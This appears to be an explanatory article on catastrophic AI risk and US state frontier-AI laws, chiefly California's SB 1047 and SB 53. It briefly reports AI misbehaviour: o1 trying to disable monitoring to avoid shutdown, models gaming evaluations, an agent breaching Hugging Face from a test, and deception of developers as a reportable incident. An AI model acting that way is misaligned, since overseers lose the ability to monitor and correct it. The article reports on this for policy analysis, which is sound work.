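# Catastrophic AI risk and AI security in US state policy

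## Frontier AI, catastrophic harm and the powers of a US state

US state lawmakers use the term "catastrophic AI risk" to mean the danger that one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models will contribute to mass casualties or enormous economic damage. Since 2024, legislators in several states have tried to reduce that danger by statute. California enacted the first such law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The three laws impose duties on the few companies that build such models, but not on the much larger number of people and businesses that use them.

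### Frontier models and training compute

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed the function text or other data and gradually change the parameters to improve the output. The resulting values are the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

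Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, and the state laws use it to decide which models they cover. California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) integer or floating-point operations. Illinois uses the same number.

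A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The threshold is a total count of these operations. The abbreviation is easy to misread. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, mistakenly spells out FLOPs as operations "per second", which measures how fast a chip runs and has no bearing on whether the law applies.

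Developers seldom publish the total, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide by a research group that tracks AI training, gives the usual rule for language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from two steps. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. To learn from that token, the computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. If the model goes through the same data more than once, the total grows in proportion.

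Training a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters on 17 trillion (1.7 × 10^13) tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over SB 53's threshold of 10^26. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, but the developer could still cross the threshold later because SB 53 also counts subsequent fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adapt a finished model or reward it for good answers. Another 5 × 10^24 operations of this training would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. For these models, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters.

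Existing models fall on both sides of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold, and that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but it labels that figure speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible, so the model could fall on either side. When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it checked this method against models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore may not know whether the law covers a model, even though its developer does.

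Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use training compute as a stand-in for that. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to pick out potentially dangerous models for closer scrutiny. A developer can calculate the compute before training begins, whereas testers can find dangerous abilities only afterwards, and they may miss some.

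The imprecision has grown, though. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. SB 53 counts the computing power used for additional training, but not what a model uses to answer.

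The threshold also stays fixed while frontier models use more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites growth in that compute of four to five times a year, and forecasts 81 released models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious case and 80 in its aggressive one. Both forecasts date from the spring of 2025 and extrapolate trends, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But it seems hard to dispute that unless legislators raise the threshold, laws written for a handful of models will come to cover dozens.

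A second test, based on revenue, limits the heaviest duties to a small number of companies. In California and Illinois, these duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. Their main duty is to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

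### Three routes to catastrophe

SB 53 treats a single incident as catastrophic if a frontier model materially contributes to it and it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The California legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as possible causes. Lawmakers in other states have similar concerns. Every US bill in CSIS's comparison covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most also cover loss of control.

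Some fear that a model could give a would-be attacker the expertise needed to build a weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That uncertainty is far from proof that a novice with a chatbot can make a working weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The same report finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model could pass the tests and still have a dangerous ability.

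The main evidence on cyberattacks from 2026 comes from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Anthropic gave only restricted access to it in April, and CSIS says the release markedly increased the Trump administration's concern about frontier AI. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might use, and the number found is not a measure of how many would lead to serious damage or how many defenders could fix first with the same model's help. Bengio and colleagues cite companies' own security analyses, which report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. Those analyses describe AI assisting human hackers, which is far short of an AI carrying out a billion-dollar attack on its own.

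Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or user set, and they cannot promptly stop it. It was the most speculative of the three fears until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that carries out tasks through software tools, with little or no step-by-step direction. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can get from a test to a real company's systems, but much weaker evidence that a model would attack anyone without such a prompt.

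Some lawmakers also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, with little human involvement. This harms nobody on its own, but they fear that abilities of all three kinds could then arrive faster than anyone can test for them.

None of this proves that a catastrophe is likely, and some of it could look overblown in a few years. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The state laws respond mostly by requiring disclosure. Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence base for later regulation. This approach is reasonable only if the warning signs come well before the disaster.

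### Safety, security and the other AI laws

AI safety concerns what a model does, such as whether it will explain how to culture a pathogen or deceive the people who supervise it, while AI security concerns who can reach, steal or subvert the system. A security failure can undo sound safety work. If a thief steals the weights of a model trained to refuse every dangerous request, the thief can retrain the copy until it no longer refuses. The Hugging Face breach involved both problems, since the agent's conduct was a safety matter and the barriers around its test were a security matter.

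State bills address catastrophic risk and security together. CSIS compared nine frameworks, six of them state bills, and found security measures in all but one, a proposal from Anthropic. The choice between the words "safety" and "security" is also partly political. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as governments turned from talk of safety towards investment and competition.

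Catastrophic-risk laws are a small part of state AI policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Most concern harm to individuals from specific uses of AI. Colorado's AI Act, as signed in May 2024, covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, an insurance policy or a home, and it put duties on both the businesses that build those systems and the businesses that use them. The National Law Review treats such laws separately from the frontier statutes. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, also discusses bills on companion chatbots and on AI in mental health treatment. Legislators have also taken up deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real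 people.

The frontier laws apply to a developer because of the scale of its training run, before anyone has come to harm. They would not apply to a lender's small, cheap software, though the lender may break a discrimination law if that software turns down qualified applicants because of their race.

### What a state may do

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, including the police power, which is the general authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of the public. States use this power to license doctors, write building codes and impose quarantines, and in 1905 the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold compulsory smallpox vaccination in Massachusetts. A state law on dangerous AI models relies on the same power, so the legislature does not need a clause in the Constitution that mentions technology.

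Enforcement usually falls to the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, who can sue a company that breaks the law. In Illinois, only the attorney general may bring a civil case under the new act, so people injured by a violation cannot sue under it. The frontier laws also give a role to some state emergency agencies, which normally handle wildfires, floods and earthquakes. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which are the kinds of events listed in the statute, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury. In California the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and in Illinois they go to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general.

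A state can act without regulating anyone, too. It buys a great deal of software and can make safety practices a condition of its contracts. It can also recognise independent verification organizations, which check a developer's models or safety practices. Few state agencies employ people who could do these checks themselves.

The dormant Commerce Clause and preemption limit a state's power to regulate frontier AI. The dormant Commerce Clause is a constitutional rule that bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has not acted. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It can be complete or partial, and the partial form that matters most here is floor preemption, which removes weaker state rules but lets more protective ones stand. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days, Illinois could keep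 its own 72-hour deadline under floor preemption but would lose it under complete preemption.

Only the federal government can use other tools, such as export controls. According to CSIS, it used export controls on June 12, 2026, to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

### Why the matter reached the states

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute on frontier AI safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), a report on a debate in Washington, described the states as moving ahead "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision. The federal arrangement is voluntary. President Trump's executive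 order of June 2 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or permit, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* points out. Unlike a state statute, the framework does not bind companies.

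OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park, so California can regulate several of the leading developers as companies based in the state. Its rules can also have effects elsewhere, because anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes for California. Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A year earlier, he had vetoed a more demanding bill by SB 53's author.

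## California's vetoed bill and its expert report, 2024 to 2025

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 48 members of the Assembly voted for it. The Senate gave its final approval on August 29, and Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Besides requiring disclosure, SB 1047 would have made developers legally responsible for how carefully they guarded against a catastrophe.

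### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The two thresholds coincide at a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. At half that price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, which would cover only runs above 2 × 10^26. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on the same duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

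The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harms". These included the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The same damage threshold applied when a model acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Harms of comparable gravity also counted. The bill did not define mass casualties, so a court would have had to settle the number. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

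The bill's central duty was reasonable care, the standard courts use in negligence cases to judge whether someone took sensible precautions. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against hackers, including well-resourced ones, and write a safety and security protocol with tests for critical harm. Before release, it had to run tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

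A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how its precautions compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Companies would therefore have had considerable freedom to choose their methods, and the legal standard would have risen as the industry improved. This flexibility also meant that no developer could have been sure in advance that it had done enough.

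A developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", promptly stopping a covered model's training and every copy under the developer's control. It did not have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' use. The bill defined such a cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about eleven and a half days.

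From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, or a court order against a violation that had not yet hurt anyone.

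### The fight over the bill

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Three of the four signatories are prominent AI researchers, and the fourth, Lawrence Lessig, is a Harvard law professor. They pointed out that developers would need no licence, would assess their own risks and would not face strict liability, under which a company pays for a disaster however careful it has been. They also argued that if investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction were right, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them, and that if the investors were wrong, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. The first half of that argument is hasty, because companies would have to pay for tests, audits and lawyers whether or not the danger is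 real.

Anthropic (2024) was more hesitant, telling Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. By then the legislature had accepted many of the company's proposed amendments, dropping a planned Frontier Model Division and narrowing the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic liked the requirement to be honest about safety protocols, since nothing at the time prevented developers from making misleading statements about them. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders too freely, and that auditors would have to measure compliance with the open-ended term "reasonable care".

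On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. It argued that weapons risks were a national security matter for federal agencies, that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision. This was nearly true, since the letter objected to state bodies as enforcers but hardly touched on what they would enforce. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) similarly called the bill premature and said that it would duplicate federal efforts. This argument is weaker now, because President Trump has since rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which was OpenAI's main example of federal progress.

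Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised more specific objections in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would stop releasing the weights if they could be liable for what a stranger did with a model. She said this would hurt the smaller companies that build on free models. She added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system that its developer could switch off at any time.

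The complaint about the shutdown switch does not fit the final text of SB 1047 well. The bill did not require developers to be able to stop downloaded copies, and businesses that rent access to a model already depend on a company that can withdraw it. The objection about liability is stronger, because a developer cannot recall published weights or stop users from removing the safeguards, and the bill required developers to consider such modifications in their tests. A cautious company might well have kept its most capable models closed. Supporters could fairly answer that a dangerous model should stay closed, and that the bill allowed the open release of a safe one.

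The bill also counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, that leaves out the cheap changes a malicious user would be most likely to make. This looks like a drafting mistake, though the developer's general duty to guard against misuse would have covered some of the gap.

Lofgren also feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians, as Meta had recently withheld some from Europe. Bengio and colleagues replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. This answers the concern about relocation, but companies could still have withheld their models. According to ThePrint, Meta warned that the bill would make the state unfavourable to AI development. Large companies seem unlikely to have abandoned the California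 market altogether, but they might plausibly have delayed some releases. The August amendments did not win over the critics in Congress. In a second letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats, the signatories acknowledged the added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems" in the bill's design.

### The veto and the problem of proxies

Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case in his veto message. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a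 high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted regulation to rest on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

Newsom had a point about small models. SB 1047 would have imposed no safety duties for a narrow model trained on virus genomes for a few million dollars. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million floor, so it could not have extended those duties to a cheap model, however dangerous. A whistleblower clause came closest to an exception, since it would have let employees of covered developers report an unreasonable risk from any model.

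However, the bill's focus on large models is a reason to pass a wider law, and the veto left both large and small models without one. Legal Dive reports that Wiener complained that companies would now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation, but a law that covered small developers would have made that problem worse. Anthropic, by contrast, had seen the bill's focus on large developers as an advantage.

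The objection about context is weaker. Context matters when harm comes from how a business uses a system, such as to screen loan applicants. But someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only a capable general-purpose chatbot, which may not be running in a high-risk setting. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argues that rules on use come too late for unsafe systems because nobody can enforce them on the users, let alone on the systems themselves. That claim is too strong for banks and employers, which the state can find and sue, but it seems right for an anonymous attacker.

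The state would need reliable tests of a model's actual risk to regulate on that basis. Lofgren had opposed SB 1047 partly because standardised tests did not yet exist.

### The expert report of June 2025

In the month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three scholars to advise the state on AI guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final version on June 17. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* as independent scholars and took no position on any bill. The report is nonetheless the fullest account of why California took up catastrophic risk.

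The expert report first cited an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual deepfakes and biased systems, and unclear but growing evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It then added newer results, many from AI companies' own tests. OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. In tests of deceptive behaviour, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5 per cent of cases when it was led to believe it would be shut down for pursuing its goal.

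Much of this evidence came from companies with a commercial interest in the results, and the deceptive behaviour occurred in artificial scenarios. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that these examples probably do not show an immediate risk.

With so little direct evidence available, the expert report drew on history. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community and did not fix known security weaknesses early on. In 1988, the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial network, the weaknesses were very hard to remove.

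The expert report uses tobacco and oil companies as warnings about secrecy. Tobacco companies paid to keep the public in doubt about the harm of smoking, which their own research had confirmed. Weaker federal tobacco rules also preempted stronger state ones. The companies eventually agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report's more positive example is seat belts, which the federal government required in new cars from 1968 despite the industry's opposition. They have since saved about 8,900 lives a year without making American cars unaffordable.

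These cases are good evidence that companies sometimes hide what they know, but not that AI companies know of a comparable danger. Bommasani and colleagues say that they do not mean to equate the industries' motives. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies, unlike the tobacco and oil companies, already publish safety reports and invite outside testing. The choice of cases is also lopsided, because the warnings in each cautionary tale proved correct. It would have been useful to include a technology that people feared but that proved harmless.

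### Acting on incomplete evidence

The report's case for acting under uncertainty is spread over several chapters. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier models are improving quickly, including in abilities that could help someone cause mass harm.
2. Some of that harm could be irreversible, though experts disagree about how likely it is.
3. Governments can reasonably act on forecasts, simulations and tests, without waiting for the harm itself.
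4. Delay has its own costs, because early design choices are hard to undo and the chance to legislate may pass.
5. Developers know the most about their models, and they disclose too little when nothing obliges them to.
6. Disclosure and outside checks cost relatively little and produce the evidence that later decisions need.

The conclusion is that the state should start with measures that generate evidence, and adjust them as it learns more.

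The main objection is that forecasts are too weak a basis for law. Lofgren made it ten months earlier, in her letter about SB 1047. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, and ample evidence that discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people.

Bommasani and colleagues answer that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. The comparison is poor because physicists can calculate the force of an explosion from well-tested theory, while no theory can predict a number of deaths from an AI model's test scores. Their second example is Britain's Stern Review of climate change, which estimated the cost of inaction at 5 per cent of GDP a year or more, against about 1 per cent for cutting emissions. Those estimates were uncertain too, but they drew on much better models than anyone has for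 AI catastrophes. Bommasani and colleagues are more convincing when they ask lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

The objection is a serious problem for a law that forbids the release of a model, because someone has to decide which risks are unreasonable. It matters much less for a law that makes a company publish its safety tests, because the shortage of evidence is the reason to require publication. But the claim that such measures are cheap needs some care. The same paper cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although it predicts far greater benefits.

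The case for action has since grown stronger. Mythos's capabilities and the Hugging Face breach gave lawmakers in 2026 better evidence on hacking and loss of control than Lofgren had in 2024, but lawmakers still have no example of an AI model causing mass casualties.

### Disclosure, outside checks and thresholds

The report's practical advice starts with how little developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers in 2024, gave them an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for their models' effects after release. Bommasani and colleagues want more public information on safety and security practices, testing before release, sources of training data and how models are used. They accept that disclosure can turn into "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing, so they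 want outsiders to check companies' claims.

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an auditor to check their compliance with the law. The report puts more weight on independent researchers who test the models themselves. Thousands of people are willing to do this work, and they bring a wider range of backgrounds than a company's own staff. But many developers prohibit it in their terms of service, and researchers who find flaws risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. The report therefore favours a safe harbour, which would give good-faith researchers the kind of legal protection that cybersecurity testers already have. Some respondents doubted that enough competent evaluators or agreed standards exist.

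Employees may know about dangers that outsiders cannot find. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company that violates its own safety policy when it releases a model may not break any law. The report suggests that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report such conduct, and perhaps contractors as well.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommends a system for reporting problems that appear after release, like those for aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could report them voluntarily. The list of events should be short at first, so that trivial reports do not distract from serious ones. Under-reporting is likely, as it is in medicine even where reports are mandatory.

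The report partly supports Newsom's reason for the veto. It describes four possible bases for a threshold: the developer's size, the cost or compute of training, the model's results in tests, and its impact once people use it. Test results and impact are closer to what lawmakers care about but, unlike compute, they are unknown before training. But compute is a poor guide to how widely people will use a model, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown that a relatively small developer could build a highly influential model.

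Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny. SB 1047 was closer to this approach than the veto message suggests, because although its protocol, audit and shutdown requirements applied to every covered model, the safeguards that counted as reasonable care depended on the risk the developer found.

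But a filter has the weakness Newsom identified, because a small and dangerous model never reaches the second stage. The European Union's AI Act handles this better. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but regulators can also consider other criteria, such as test results and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to models below that threshold. The report also advised against general measures of a developer's size, but California included a revenue test in SB 53.

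The report contains no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models or its full-shutdown requirement. It also leaves out the Board of Frontier Models that would have approved the state's regulations, the penalties based on training costs and the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to decide whether a company had been careful enough. The report relies instead on researchers, journalists, the public and existing regulators to act on what companies disclose. Wiener took much the same approach in SB 53. The shutdown idea did not return until California's proposals of November 2026.

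## California's SB 53

Wiener's second attempt, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), became law when Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and took effect in January 2026. *California’s SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 and an attempt to put the expert report's recommendations into law. The act requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and lets the attorney general seek penalties from those that break them, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

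### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the act's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The official text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), builds the definition from five conditions, and a risk must meet all of them:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk before its release.
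3. That activity would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
4. The harm would arise from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

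The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up slowly. If criminals used a model for 100 unconnected thefts of $20 million each, the losses would reach $2 billion without meeting the definition.

The condition about human oversight matters even more. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid and causes $2 billion in damage, twice the threshold, the attack seems to fall outside the definition because a human supervised it. Companies' security analyses mostly describe this kind of human-directed hacking. The weapons clause has no such condition, so it covers a terrorist who gets expert-level help from a chatbot.

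The act also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The act also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

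### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers must report four kinds of event, and the act requires different levels of harm for some of them. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, unauthorised copying or alteration of the weights, and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury, though one injured person is enough. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised must involve more than 50 victims or more than $1 billion in damage.

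Deception by a model is the only category of reportable incident that requires no harm. A developer must report it if a frontier model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This exception is sensible because testers routinely provoke such behaviour, and reporting every case would flood the state with reports. But the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and it has an interest in concluding that it has not.

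These definitions leave out some alarming events. A foreign intelligence service could copy all of a model's weights, and the company would not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt. A runaway agent could do $900 million of damage to other companies' computers, and its developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the act describes. The same limits would apply to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which had no reported injuries.

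### What developers must do

Some of the act's duties apply to every frontier developer, while others apply only to large ones.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Must write, publish and follow one |
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts about the model | Summaries of risk assessments as well |
| Risk from internal use | No duty | Regular summaries to Cal OES |
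| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Same |
| False or misleading statements | Ban covers catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Ban also covers compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation | Anonymous internal channel as well |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a rich company cannot avoid it by putting its models in a small subsidiary. A start-up that earned $300 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2027.

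A large developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten subjects. The developer must describe how it draws on national and international standards, how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, its response to critical safety incidents, and its internal governance. Finally, it must describe how it updates the framework and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

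The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. CSIS notes, for example, that the act requires developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. A company that uses none could apparently comply by publishing that fact.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include this in its system card, the technical report that companies often publish with a model. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity,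 public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they remove as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

The act does not require a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally, because it does not treat internal use as deployment. Large developers must send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The act does not specify what an assessment must involve, so the value of a summary depends on how seriously the company addresses internal use in its framework.

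Developers must report incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. When an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also violates the California act.

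The ban on materially false or misleading statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The duty to comply with a framework has no such exception. A large developer that misread its own framework in good faith might therefore escape liability for its public statements but still face a penalty for failing to comply with the framework.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. If it loses, it may have to pay the employee's legal fees. Large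 developers must send monthly updates to anyone who uses the anonymous channel, and must share the disclosures every quarter with their officers and directors, except those the complaint is about.

However, these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who notices something dangerous, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers lawbreaking better than it covers danger. SB 53 also leaves out contractors, though the expert report suggested covering them. These provisions are broader than the rest of the act in that they cover danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations.

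### Promises with legal force

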